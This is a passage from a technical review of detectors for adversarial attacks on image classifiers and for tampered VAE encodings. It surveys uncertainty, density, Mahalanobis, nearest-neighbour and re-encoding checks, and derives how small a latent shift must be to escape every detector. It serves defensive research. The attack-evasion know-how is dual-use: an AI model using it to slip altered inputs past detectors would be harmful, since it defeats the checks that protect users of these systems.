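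Malinin and Gales suggest flagging an input if its uncertainty is too far above or below a typical value. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, tried such a rule with Gaussian processes, models whose uncertainty usually grows with distance from the training data. They rejected any input whose variance or average score fell outside the range covering 95% of clean inputs.

The rule worked well on spam email, except against Carlini–Wagner attacks. Its results were mixed on the 1-versus-9 digit task, and poor on the 3-versus-8 task and on malware. Missed attacks mattered less on malware because the models still classified most of the altered files correctly. On the 3-versus-8 task, many altered digits both fooled the model and escaped detection.

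Carlini–Wagner attacks that kept the L2 norm small were the hardest to detect. The model in these experiments also used L2 distance to judge how similar two inputs were, and Grosse and colleagues suspect a connection. If they are right, attacks are harder to detect when they minimize the same distance the model uses. They did not test a model that uses another distance.

### Uncertainty across a latent space

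Smith and Gal also mapped uncertainty over the latent space of a VAE. They trained the VAE on MNIST with only two numbers per encoding so that they could plot the space in two dimensions. For each point, they decoded an image and recorded a dropout classifier's uncertainty about it. This is essentially the alarm that Creswell and colleagues suggested.

Near the training data, the map matched the theory's prediction that images decoded from between two clusters of digits would be ambiguous, with high predictive entropy and low mutual information. A related test compared two ways of mixing 3,000 pairs of digits. Averaging the encodings of two different digits gave an ambiguous but digit-like image, with high entropy and low mutual information. Averaging their pixels gave one digit faintly overlaid on another, unlike anything in the training set, and both entropy and mutual information rose.

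Further from the data, the map had holes where the classifier was very confident although the decoded images were nonsense. It confidently classified one meaningless shape as a 2. These holes are different from the holes in a VAE's prior. Smith and Gal attribute them to dropout's rough approximation of the posterior, which tends to capture the neighbourhood of one good set of parameters and miss other sets that fit the training data equally well but would give different predictions for the nonsense images.

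Combining several dropout networks trained from different starting points filled some of the holes. Smith and Gal caution that even such an ensemble may not capture the true posterior, and they leave attacks that exploit the holes to future work. An attacker who can write any encoding could aim for a hole directly, although a person looking at the decoded image would probably notice something wrong. A two-dimensional map gives little idea of how common the holes are in a 200-dimensional space.

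The smile attack doesn't need a hole. If the altered encoding decodes to a convincing smiling face, "smile" is the correct label, and a better estimate of the classifier's uncertainty would only confirm it. Uncertainty about the label can expose an image that the classifier misreads, but it can't show that a well-formed image differs from the one the sender encoded.

### Teaching a network to be uncertain

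Dropout and ensembles rely on predictions disagreeing on unfamiliar inputs without being trained to do so. Malinin and Gales instead trained a network to output high uncertainty on such inputs. Their prior network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, as an evidential network does, but is trained on both a familiar and an unfamiliar set of images. The training target is a sharp distribution around the correct class for familiar images, and a flat distribution, in which all sets of class probabilities are equally likely, for unfamiliar ones. They used CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different categories, as the unfamiliar one.

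This taught the network about unfamiliar photographs but not much about attacked ones. The two iterative attacks still changed the prediction and escaped detection up to 80% of the time. Malinin and Gales then trained another network with images altered by the fast gradient method as additional unfamiliar examples. The iterative attacks' peak success rate fell to 15%, even though the training had not included them. The network's error rate on clean images was 8.2%, close to an ordinary network's 8.0%.

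These results are old, and the attacks were weak by current standards, with only ten steps in each iterative attack. Malinin and Gales asked for tests against stronger attacks that try to evade detection. Their results still show that the examples used in training can matter more than the choice of uncertainty score, since both prior networks used mutual information.

### Evidential detectors in 2025 and 2026

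Recent evidential detectors often borrow the idea of an ensemble, but they vary the input instead of the model. *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025) explains that a single pass is risky because nothing else can correct the network if it is confidently wrong. The method alters an image in several ways that should preserve its label, then runs the trained network on each version without retraining it. It measures how much the evidence for each class varies between versions, and whether several classes have strong evidence at once. The more conflict it finds, the more it reduces the total evidence, which raises the uncertainty.

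The tests used projected gradient descent under the L2 norm. The table converts some of the results into detection and false alarm rates by counting every rejected input as flagged. The unfamiliar images were small pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST for the MNIST model, and photographs of house numbers from SVHN for the CIFAR-10 model.

| Method | MNIST: detection | MNIST: false alarms | CIFAR-10: detection | CIFAR-10: false alarms |
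|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain evidential network | 48% | 3% | 80% | 33% |
| Evidential network with smoothing | 51% | 4% | 97% | 34% |
| Several copies, no conflict measure | 84% | 5% | 98% | 39% |
| Several copies with conflict measure | 84% | 6% | 99% | 45% |

*Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2026), the conference version, reports that the method cuts the share of attacked inputs accepted by up to about 90% compared with a plain evidential network. But most of the gain in these two tests came from using several copies. Adding the conflict measure made almost no difference on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it raised detection by about one percentage point and false alarms by six. Smoothing, an older method that steadies predictions against small changes to the input, did nearly as well on CIFAR-10 with far fewer false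 alarms, but it barely helped on MNIST.

A detector that rejects 45% of clean images is of little use in most applications. The attacked images also seem to have come from the unfamiliar datasets. The paper's illustration shows a picture of clothing that the attacker alters until the digit classifier accepts it, and the plain network's detection rate on MNIST depends heavily on which unfamiliar dataset is used. If the attacked images did come from those datasets, the figures measure how well the detector rejects altered images of an unfamiliar kind. They are weaker evidence of how well it would detect a photograph of a cat altered so that the classifier labels it a dog.

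*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) tested a wider range of attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. One network in the system is trained to recognise clean images and five kinds of attack. Another part makes ten randomly altered copies of each image, for example by flipping, blurring or compressing it, and runs an image classifier on them. It then computes five numbers: how often the predicted label changes, how far the labels disagree with the majority, how similar the encodings stay in an early layer, how similar they stay in a middle layer, and the average entropy. An evidential classifier turns these numbers into a verdict and an uncertainty.

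The AUC was 0.96 for the one-step fast gradient method and 0.94 for projected gradient descent. It was 0.91 for adversarial patches, which change a small area heavily, 0.89 for changes to features such as texture, and 0.88 for geometric changes such as rotation. It was 0.87 for projected gradient descent combined with geometric changes, a combination that had not appeared in training. Boughdiri and colleagues also report AUCs of about 0.84 to 0.86 for three established attacks missing from the training set, including Carlini–Wagner under L2.

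Attacked images had much higher entropy than clean ones in this system, the opposite of what Smith and Gal found. The entropy here measures the detector's uncertainty about the type of input. The attacks targeted the image classifier, so the attackers had no reason to lower the detector's entropy.

When Boughdiri and colleagues replaced the evidential classifier with an ordinary one, the overall AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.86, a larger drop than from removing any other single part. It is hard to say why, because the code may differ from the paper's description. According to the paper, the evidential classifier learned only from clean images, but it is supposed to name five kinds of attack, which it could not learn without examples. The printed algorithm also never passes the attack-recognition network's output to the final classifier, yet removing that network lowered the AUC to 0.88.

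Uncertainty estimates work less well against stronger attacks on the classifier itself. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckveldt, 2026) compared classifiers trained on attacked images to resist such attacks, and let each one reject the inputs about which it was most uncertain. It used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel under L-infinity. On CIFAR-10, three of the best earlier methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked inputs while keeping errors to at most 5% of accepted predictions. Methods that resisted more attacks did not reliably give better uncertainty estimates, and many of the remaining errors were confident.

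Their own method trains an evidential network to give similar evidence for an image before and after an attack. The main error measure is the share of all inputs that the network accepts but gets wrong, averaged over rejection thresholds. This error fell from 7.7% for the best earlier method to 6.5% across clean and attacked images together, while average accuracy rose from 70.3% to 71.8%. Almost all of the benefit depended on training against attacks. Without the training term that keeps the evidence similar, average accuracy dropped from 71.5% to 20.1% in one test, so evidential outputs alone gave no protection.

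*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) found that the success of this kind of training depends on how strongly it penalises evidence for wrong classes, and that an unsuitable setting can make it ineffective. Bayesian networks are vulnerable too, because an attacker can target the uncertainty itself. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found that such an attack can nearly erase the difference in predictive entropy between familiar and unfamiliar images. Boughdiri and colleagues report no such attack on their detector. Some detectors add a separate source of evidence. In 2017, Feinman and colleagues combined dropout variance with a measure of how unusual the encoding is.

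## Can the encoding itself be inspected for tampering?

Inspecting an encoding can reveal tampering that moves it away from the region where clean encodings lie, but not a change that turns one ordinary encoding into another. Researchers describe this region in several ways, so an altered encoding may look unusual under one description and ordinary under another.

### Why an attacked encoding might look odd

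Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from the idea that natural data lie on a manifold, a thin and possibly curved surface inside a much larger space. For example, a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, but most combinations of those numbers look like noise. Moving a picture along the surface can change what it shows. An adversarial change alters the model's answer but not what a person sees, so Feinman and colleagues assume it pushes the picture off the surface.

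They distinguish three places where the encoding of a class A picture may end up when an attacker has made the model predict class B.

- **Far from class B's surface.** Few training examples of class B have similar encodings, so a measure of density should expose the attack.
- **Close to class B's surface and close to the decision boundary.** The density may look normal, but slightly different versions of the model may disagree about the label, so dropout variance should be high.
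- **Close to class B's surface but far from the boundary.** This can happen if the surface has a pocket that clean data leave empty. Density and dropout variance can both look normal, and detection is very difficult.

The smile attack of Creswell and colleagues doesn't fit any of these cases because it changes the picture's true content. The argument that an altered encoding leaves the surface depends on that content staying the same, so the encoding in this attack may stay on the surface.

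The assumption is also disputed for ordinary attacks on images. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) note in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* that Gilmer and colleagues challenged it with an artificial task in which a network classifies points on spheres.

### Density in the last hidden layer

Feinman and colleagues measured density in the network's last hidden layer, because they expected the surfaces to be simpler there than among the pixels. Let φ(x) be the encoding of input x in that layer. If the network predicts class t, the density score is

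K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ of class t. The bandwidth σ determines how close a training encoding must be to count. If σ is 1, a training encoding at distance 1 adds 0.37 to the score, and one at distance 3 adds only 0.0001. A low total is suspicious. With too small a bandwidth, many clean encodings also fall into gaps between training examples. With too large a bandwidth, the score barely changes from one place to another.

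The researchers followed a few MNIST digits through the steps of an iterative attack. The density for the true class fell while the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the predicted label changed.

The full detector combined this density with dropout variance over 50 passes. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the two scores into a probability, learned to separate attacked images from clean and randomly noisy ones. The overall AUC was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.902 on SVHN's house numbers, and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for each attack, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

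| Attack | Average L2 size | Uncertainty rose | Density fell | AUC of both scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 2.74 | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.72 |
| Basic iterative, stopped at the boundary | 0.48 | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.81 |
| Basic iterative, continued far past it | 2.14 | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.95 |
| Saliency map (large changes to chosen pixels) | 3.45 | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.92 |
| Carlini–Wagner, few pixels | 2.70 | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.92 |

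When the iterative attack continued far past the boundary, uncertainty rose for only 4% of the images, but density fell for almost 99%. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains that uncertainty is low because switching off half of the units in a layer doesn't change the prediction much that far from the boundary. The distance probably also explains the fall in density. The attack keeps raising the wrong class's score regardless of where that class's training encodings lie, so the encoding can overshoot them.

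The percentages in the table compare each attacked image with its own original, which a defender doesn't have, so they aren't detection rates. The AUC is a better guide to performance. How much an attack changes the pixels doesn't determine how easy it is to detect. The attack that stopped at the boundary changed a typical pixel value by about 2/255, yet it was easier to detect than the fast gradient attack, which changed it by about 13/255. The MNIST attacks were much larger, typically changing pixel values by 9% to 22% of the brightness range.

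Feinman and colleagues describe their method as oblivious to the attack algorithm. The two scores are, but the logistic regression that weights them was fitted to examples of the same attacks used in the test.

A detector trained on one attack can fail on another. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) combined kernel density with the top-class probability and trained the detector only on fast gradient attacks. Against the basic iterative method on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.03 for one network and 0.16 for another, so it usually ranked attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. The uncertainty measure probably caused this failure. When Ma and colleagues trained detectors on fast gradient attacks and tested them on a long iterative attack, dropout variance alone had an AUC of 0.03, while density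 alone had 0.90.

### Distance measured in standard deviations

Kernel density as defined above treats every direction in the latent space alike, but clean encodings usually vary more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. For an encoding z and a class c with mean encoding μ_c, its square is

d²(z, c) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the elements vary and how they vary together. Multiplying by its inverse turns distances into numbers of standard deviations. The detector computes d² for every class and uses the smallest value as its score.

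Suppose the two-dimensional encodings of one class follow a Gaussian distribution centred on (0, 0), with uncorrelated elements whose standard deviations are 3 and 0.5, respectively. Then d² = z₁²/9 + z₂²/0.25. An attacker starts with the encoding (0, 0) and tries two shifts.

| Altered encoding | Length of shift | d² | Clean encodings with a larger d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 9 | 1.1% |
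| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 61% |

A threshold of d² = 6 gives a 5% false alarm rate. The shorter shift exceeds this threshold because clean encodings hardly vary in that direction. The other shift is twice as long but falls well within the normal range.

If a second class has its centre at (12, 0), a shift of length 12 takes the encoding from the centre of one class to the centre of the other. The smallest d² there is zero, so the longest of the three shifts looks the least suspicious.

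Lee and colleagues use one covariance matrix for all classes. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that a single class usually has too few examples to estimate its own matrix reliably. Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. If each class is Gaussian and all classes share a covariance matrix, the probability of each class given the encoding has exactly the form that a standard classifier's last layer computes. They take this as a sign that a trained classifier's encodings might be Gaussian.

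The argument doesn't prove it, because other distributions can lead to the same class probabilities. The experiments support it better, since assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network itself.

Two additions make the detector stronger. The first computes the distance at several layers and adds the results, using weights that a logistic regression learns from examples. The second changes each input slightly to reduce its distance, which tended to separate familiar from unfamiliar images in experiments.

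Lee and colleagues tested these additions on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using images of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. Without the additions, the AUC was 0.939, but the detector found only 54.5% of the house numbers at a 5% false alarm rate. Using both raised the AUC to 0.991 and the detection rate to 96.4%.

### Do the nearest neighbours agree?

Another approach looks at the labels of the nearest training examples, without assuming any shape for the clean region. The detector in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds the 75 training examples whose encodings are closest to that of the input x at each layer. For a candidate label j, it counts the neighbours across all layers whose label is not j, giving α(x, j). A high count means that the training data give the label little support.

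To judge whether a count is unusually high, the detector uses a calibration set of clean images that played no part in training. For each calibration image it computes the count for the true label. The support for label j is then

p_j(x) = share of calibration images whose count is at least α(x, j).

The detector predicts the label with the largest p_j, and that value is the prediction's credibility. Suppose the network has four layers, giving 300 neighbours, and 60 of them disagree with the predicted label. If 15 of 750 calibration images have 60 or more disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 0.02.

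This scale makes false alarms easy to control. If the clean images in use resemble the calibration set, flagging every image with a credibility below 0.05 should flag at most about 5% of the clean ones. Papernot and McDaniel report that most attacked images had a credibility below 0.5. That is a modest result, because as many as half of clean images can also fall below 0.5.

The neighbours also corrected some of the network's mistakes. The table compares the accuracy of the network alone with that of the neighbour method. The iterative attack's L-infinity limit, as a share of the pixel range, was 0.25 on MNIST, 0.05 on SVHN and 0.1 on the traffic signs.

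| Dataset | Iterative: network | Iterative: neighbours | Carlini–Wagner: network | Carlini–Wagner: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7% | 16.8% | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | 4.7% | 17.9% | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | 6.5% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The large gains against Carlini–Wagner come from the early layers, where an attacked image often still has neighbours of its true class. The small pixel changes grow as they pass through the network, and the encoding moves to the wrong class only in later layers. The iterative attack seems to give the image more features of the wrong class from the start.

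If an attacker writes the encoding directly, every layer the receiver can inspect comes after the change, so all of them may agree on the false label. Comparing the encoding with its nearest training examples can then expose the attack only if the altered encoding lies between classes or far from all of them.

### How quickly the neighbourhood fills up

Ma and colleagues constructed an example in which density fails to distinguish an attacked point from a clean one. Both points have 50 neighbours within a fixed distance, the same average distance to those neighbours and the same kernel density. But the clean point's neighbours lie roughly along a line, while the attacked point's neighbours spread out in more directions.

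Local intrinsic dimensionality measures this difference. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the area inside by four. In three-dimensional space it multiplies the volume by eight, and in m dimensions by 2ᵐ. One can therefore estimate m from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours in increasing order, the estimate is

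LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an estimate of 1.4. Neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give a higher estimate, 7.1, because their distances are nearly equal. Multiplying every distance by ten changes neither estimate, so the score contains information that density doesn't. In the constructed example, the score was 1.53 for the clean point and 4.36 for the attacked one.

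Attacked encodings should have high values for two reasons. An attacker can change every element of the input, so the encoding can move in many more directions than natural variation allows. An attacked encoding also lies near the surfaces of several classes, and neighbours from different surfaces together fill more dimensions than neighbours from a single surface.

The detector of Ma and colleagues computes the estimate at every layer, comparing each image with only 100 randomly chosen clean images, and combines the results with a logistic regression. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.99 against a Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and 0.82 against the fast gradient method. A detector combining density and dropout variance scored 0.94 and 0.70 on the same two attacks.

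Lee and colleagues compared the detectors on a different CIFAR-10 network. The table gives each detector's AUC when its training included the attack being tested, and when it included only fast gradient attacks. The DeepFool attack uses geometry to find a nearby point across the decision boundary.

| Score | Basic iterative: included / not included | DeepFool: included / not included | Carlini–Wagner: included / not included |
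|---|---|---|---|
| Density and top-class probability | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.56 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.72 | 0.82 / 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.78 | 0.96 / 0.94 |

The Mahalanobis detector did best, though its AUC for DeepFool fell to 0.78 when it wasn't trained on that attack. The paper's introduction gives 95.8% as the detection rate for Carlini–Wagner attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, but the results section gives the same number as an AUC. The results section is probably correct, so the detection rate may be much lower.

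Local intrinsic dimensionality had an AUC of 0.82 here against a Carlini–Wagner attack under L2, compared with 0.99 in the tests by Ma and colleagues. Both tests used CIFAR-10 but different networks and implementations of the attack, so a single published AUC is a poor guide to how well a detector will work elsewhere. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found a more serious failure. The score was ineffective against attacks computed on another network and transferred, even though the attacker knew less than the one in the original tests.

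### How probable is the encoding?

A generative model, such as a VAE, can estimate how probable an input is, and a detector can flag improbable inputs. For encodings of a VAE with a standard Gaussian prior, the simplest version uses ln p(z) = −½‖z‖² + constant, so it flags encodings far from zero. On its own, this test would accept the all-zero encoding because it is the most probable single point, even though clean encodings in 200 dimensions typically have a length of about 14 and practically none lie near zero.

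Li and colleagues used a model's probability estimates both to classify images and to detect adversarial ones. The model estimates the joint probability p(x, y) of an image and each label, and predicts the label with the highest value. It estimates p(x, y) by drawing ten encodings z from an encoder q and averaging p(x, z, y)/q(z|x, y). One detector flags an image if −log p(x) exceeds a threshold. Another flags it if −log p(x, y) for the predicted label y exceeds a threshold, since a cat image altered to be classified as a dog should still have a low joint probability with the label "dog". They set both thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate on clean training data.

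On MNIST, the detectors caught attacks with an L-infinity size of 0.3 or more, where the distortion was easy to see. On CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and frogs, they missed attacks of size 0.1, or about 25/255, although these were visible and usually succeeded. They also missed many Carlini–Wagner attacks on these pictures when the distortion was small. The attackers targeted only the classifier.

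Li and colleagues suspect that measuring error pixel by pixel limited their model's detection. Detection based on p(x, y) worked much better when they modelled encodings from a middle layer of an existing classifier instead of the pixels. This supports inspecting encodings, but the result depends on the choice of layer.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) explain in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* why the choice of layer matters. If a layer stretches part of the clean region tenfold in one direction, the density there falls to a tenth, even though the images are just as common as before. The same image can therefore fall in a dense area of one layer and a sparse area of the next.

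A density threshold provably gives the best possible AUC if unfamiliar data are spread evenly over the space. The proof doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker can choose encodings where clean data are dense instead of spreading them evenly.

### Decoding and encoding again

A receiver who has both the encoder E and the decoder D can check whether an encoding is consistent with the image it produces. The receiver decodes z, encodes the resulting image, and measures the difference:

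score = ‖E(D(z)) − z‖.

For a clean encoding, the decoded image should resemble the original photograph, so encoding it again should give a similar vector. If the attacker has moved z to a place the encoder never uses, the second encoding will probably differ from z.

In a VAE, even clean encodings contain random noise, and some elements are much noisier than others. A better score would divide each difference by the encoder's standard deviation σ for that element. Shifts much smaller than σ would still be indistinguishable from the noise.

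The check has the same weakness as the others against the smile attack. If the altered encoding decodes to a convincing smiling face, the encoder may return nearly the same encoding when given that face. Creswell and colleagues add the same vector to every face's encoding, which might leave a detectable inconsistency for some faces, but they did not test this.

The sender is much better placed to detect the attack in Kos and colleagues' example, where the encoding of a kitten picture decodes to a payment request, because the sender has the original picture x. Decoding the encoding z before transmission and comparing D(z) with x would reveal the change. The attacker can't evade this comparison without giving up the attack, since one decoded image can't resemble both the kitten and the payment request. The comparison might still miss a small but important change, such as one digit in an account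 number, if it only measures the overall difference.

Some detectors use the difference between an input and its reconstruction, called the reconstruction error, to decide whether the input belongs to a known class. For example, an autoencoder trained only on images of the digit 8 should reconstruct other digits badly. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) shows that attackers can manipulate this error too. The paper's attacker raises the error for familiar images and lowers it for unfamiliar ones, while keeping the changes to each image within an L-infinity limit. Unlike the attacker in the kitten example, this one doesn't need the reconstruction to show anything in particular.

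Lo and colleagues' defence reduces the encoding to a few principal components, the directions in which the encodings vary most, and then restores it to its original size before decoding. This removes changes in all other directions. They report consistent improvements across eight attacks, five datasets and seven detectors. They point out that the method suits this task because the autoencoder only has to represent one class. A classifier with many categories might lose information it needs.

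### Latent detectors in 2025 and 2026

Järve and colleagues compared several latent scores on encodings from a ResNet-18 classifier. They tested unfamiliar photographs, not attacks, so the results have no perturbation size. The table gives the AUC for the harder test sets, whose images resemble the training data. The diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise from encodings instead of images. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes.

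| Score | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Probability under a diffusion model | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Probability under one Gaussian | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Kernel density | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The simple distance scores did best. Kernel density did little better than guessing, although Feinman and colleagues' detector may have an advantage because it compares an encoding only with training examples of the predicted class. The diffusion model worked well on ten classes but failed on 200, and Järve and colleagues suspect that it was too small or needed more training.

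Unfamiliar photographs are in one respect easier to detect than a careful attack, because nobody has chosen them to have familiar encodings. Recent results on attacks are mixed. The AEGIS detector of Boughdiri and colleagues, which relies partly on encodings, did well, but the distance test of He and colleagues missed most altered encodings of tabular data.

Better scores may not be enough if the network encodes unfamiliar inputs much as it encodes familiar ones. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) recorded which connections between neurons contributed most for each class, using ordinary photographs and stylised versions of the same kinds of object. The patterns for stylised images were often close to those for ordinary classes. They suggest that reliable detection may require changing how the network learns, since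 a score added after training can use only the differences that the encodings preserve.

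## How small must a shift be to escape every detector?

The size of shift that can escape every detector depends on how clean encodings are distributed and how the attacker chooses the shift. In the simplest case, clean encodings follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the attacker adds the same vector to all of them. If that vector has an L2 length of 0.5, no detector's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by more than about 20 percentage points. An attacker who chooses the shift according to the class of each encoding can sometimes make a much larger change that no statistical test can detect.

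### Testing one element at a time

Creswell and colleagues estimated how likely an inspector would be to notice their attack. They assumed that the 200 elements of a clean encoding are independent draws from a standard Gaussian. About 99.5% of such draws lie between −2.807 and 2.807, so their inspector flags an element that falls outside this range. If the attacker adds δ to an element, the probability that the inspector flags it is

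P(δ) = 1 − Φ(2.807 − δ) + Φ(−2.807 − δ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw is below t. This gives about 4% for a shift of 1, 20% for a shift of 2 and 98% for a shift of 5. Creswell and colleagues add that one could use the formula in training to keep the probability of detection below a chosen level.

They did not calculate how often the test would flag a clean encoding. An inspector who doesn't know which element the attacker changed has to test all 200, and a clean encoding passes only if every element is within the range. Each element has a 99.5% chance of that, so all 200 pass with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%, and the test flags the other 63% of clean encodings. Adding 2 to one element raises the chance of a flag only to 71%.

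To bring the false alarm rate down to 5%, the inspector must widen the range to ±3.66. The test then flags 92% of encodings with a shift of 5 in one element, but only 10% with a shift of 2 and 5% with a shift of 1, which is about the same rate as for unaltered encodings.

### A limit on every detector

Testing each element separately may not be the best method, but the total variation distance between two distributions limits how well any method can do. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, define this distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes.

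Any detector with a fixed threshold flags a fixed set of encodings and accepts the rest. Its false alarm rate is the probability that it flags a clean encoding, and its detection rate is the probability that it flags an attacked one. The difference between the two rates therefore can't exceed the total variation distance between the clean and attacked distributions. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) states the equivalent bound that the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least one minus this distance. In that paper, the detector is someone trying to work out from published statistics whether a dataset includes a particular person.

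Suppose clean encodings follow N(0, I), the standard Gaussian in 200 dimensions, and the attacker adds a fixed vector Δ with L2 length r. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026), a paper on forecasting, sets out how to calculate the distance between two such Gaussians:

1. Rotate the space so that Δ points along the first axis. A standard Gaussian is the same in every direction, so the rotation doesn't change the clean distribution. The other 199 elements now have the same distribution with and without the attack, so they provide no evidence.
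2. Compare the first element alone. Its distribution is a bell curve centred on 0 for clean encodings and on r for attacked ones. The curves have the same width and cross once, at r/2.
3. Flag every value above r/2, where the attacked distribution has the higher density. This catches a share Φ(r/2) of attacked encodings and flags a share 1 − Φ(r/2) of clean ones.

Subtracting the second share from the first gives the limit:

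detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ 2Φ(r/2) − 1.

Devroye and colleagues give the equivalent formula for any two Gaussians with the same covariance matrix. For small shifts, *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives a limit close to r/√(2π), or about 0.4 times the length r. These are general results in probability, so applying them to tampered encodings is an inference, not a published finding about attacks.

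For a shift of length 1, the rule that gives the largest difference between detection and false alarm rates catches 69% of attacked encodings but also flags 31% of clean ones. An inspector who wants fewer false alarms has to raise the threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test at any false alarm rate flags encodings for which the attacked density is high relative to the clean density. Rearranging a formula from Dong and colleagues gives the highest possible detection rate for a shift of length r as Φ(r − t), where t is the threshold that clean draws exceed at the chosen false alarm rate. This threshold is 1.645 for a false alarm rate of 5% and 2.326 for 1%.

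| L2 length of shift | Largest difference between the rates | Best detection rate at 5% false alarms | Best detection rate at 1% false alarms | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 13% | 3% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 26% | 9% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 64% | 37% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 91% | 75% | 0.98 |

Dong and colleagues consider a value of 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 basically not private, because at 3 an observer can keep both error rates down to 7%. An attacker can use the same scale to measure how hard a shift is to detect.

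The limit also applies to detectors that never look at the encoding directly. A receiver can decode the encoding, measure a classifier's uncertainty about the image, or encode the image again, but it computes all of these results from the same 200 numbers. Dong and colleagues prove that processing data, even with added randomness, can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. The limit therefore holds for uncertainty alarms, density scores and re-encoding checks, even if the receiver combines them.

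A detector can exceed this limit only with additional information, such as an authentication code or the original photograph. Someone who has the photograph and the encoder can compute the mean μ of the photograph's encoding and only has to allow for the encoder's random noise. If that noise has a standard deviation of σ in every element, the limit for a shift of length r becomes 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1. With σ = 0.1, the limit for a shift of length 0.5 rises from 0.20 to 0.99.

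Buzhinsky and colleagues searched for the smallest latent shifts that changed a classifier's answer. They report each shift's length divided by the square root of the number of elements in the encoding. Converted back to L2 lengths, the averages run from 1.1 to 2.4 for photographs of faces and scenes (511 elements) and from 2.4 to 3.0 for handwritten digits (64 elements). The limit is about 0.42 for a length of 1.1 and about 0.77 for a length of 2.4, so the best possible detector would catch many of these shifts but miss many others.

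This comparison is rough. Buzhinsky and colleagues found a different shift for each image, whereas the limit assumes one fixed vector. They also shrank each encoding towards zero before searching and did not count the shrinking as part of the shift. But they note that their search was imperfect, so shorter shifts may exist.

### How much does the inspector know about the direction?

An inspector must know the direction of Δ to reach the limit. One who doesn't know it can test the total length of the encoding instead. The squared length of a clean encoding with 200 elements averages 200, with a standard deviation of 20, and exceeds 234 about 5% of the time. A shift of length r raises the average by r², so the squared length has even odds of exceeding 234 when r² is about 35, or r is about 5.9. An inspector who knows the direction has the same odds of detecting a shift of length 1.6.

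*Adaptive estimation of the sparsity in the Gaussian vector model* (2017) describes this test in general terms as working well when the squared length of the shift is large compared with the square root of the number of elements. The required length therefore grows with the fourth root of the number of elements, d^(1/4). *Minimax Euclidean Separation Rates for Testing Convex Hypotheses in ℝᵈ* (Blanchard, Carpentier and Gutzeit, 2017) explains that no test that has to work for every direction can improve on this growth rate. If the inspector only needs to know whether the encoding has crossed a flat boundary, the test in effect covers one known direction, and the required length does not depend on the number of elements.

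If the attacker draws the direction of the shift uniformly at random and keeps it secret, no test does better than the length test. The best test has to average over all directions, and that average depends only on the length of the encoding.

But a random shift has little effect on the output, and an inspector with copies of the decoder and classifier can search for the directions that have a large effect. The table shows how knowing these directions changes the length of shift that an inspector has a 50% chance of detecting, with 200 elements and a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

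| What the inspector knows | L2 length for even odds |
|---|---|
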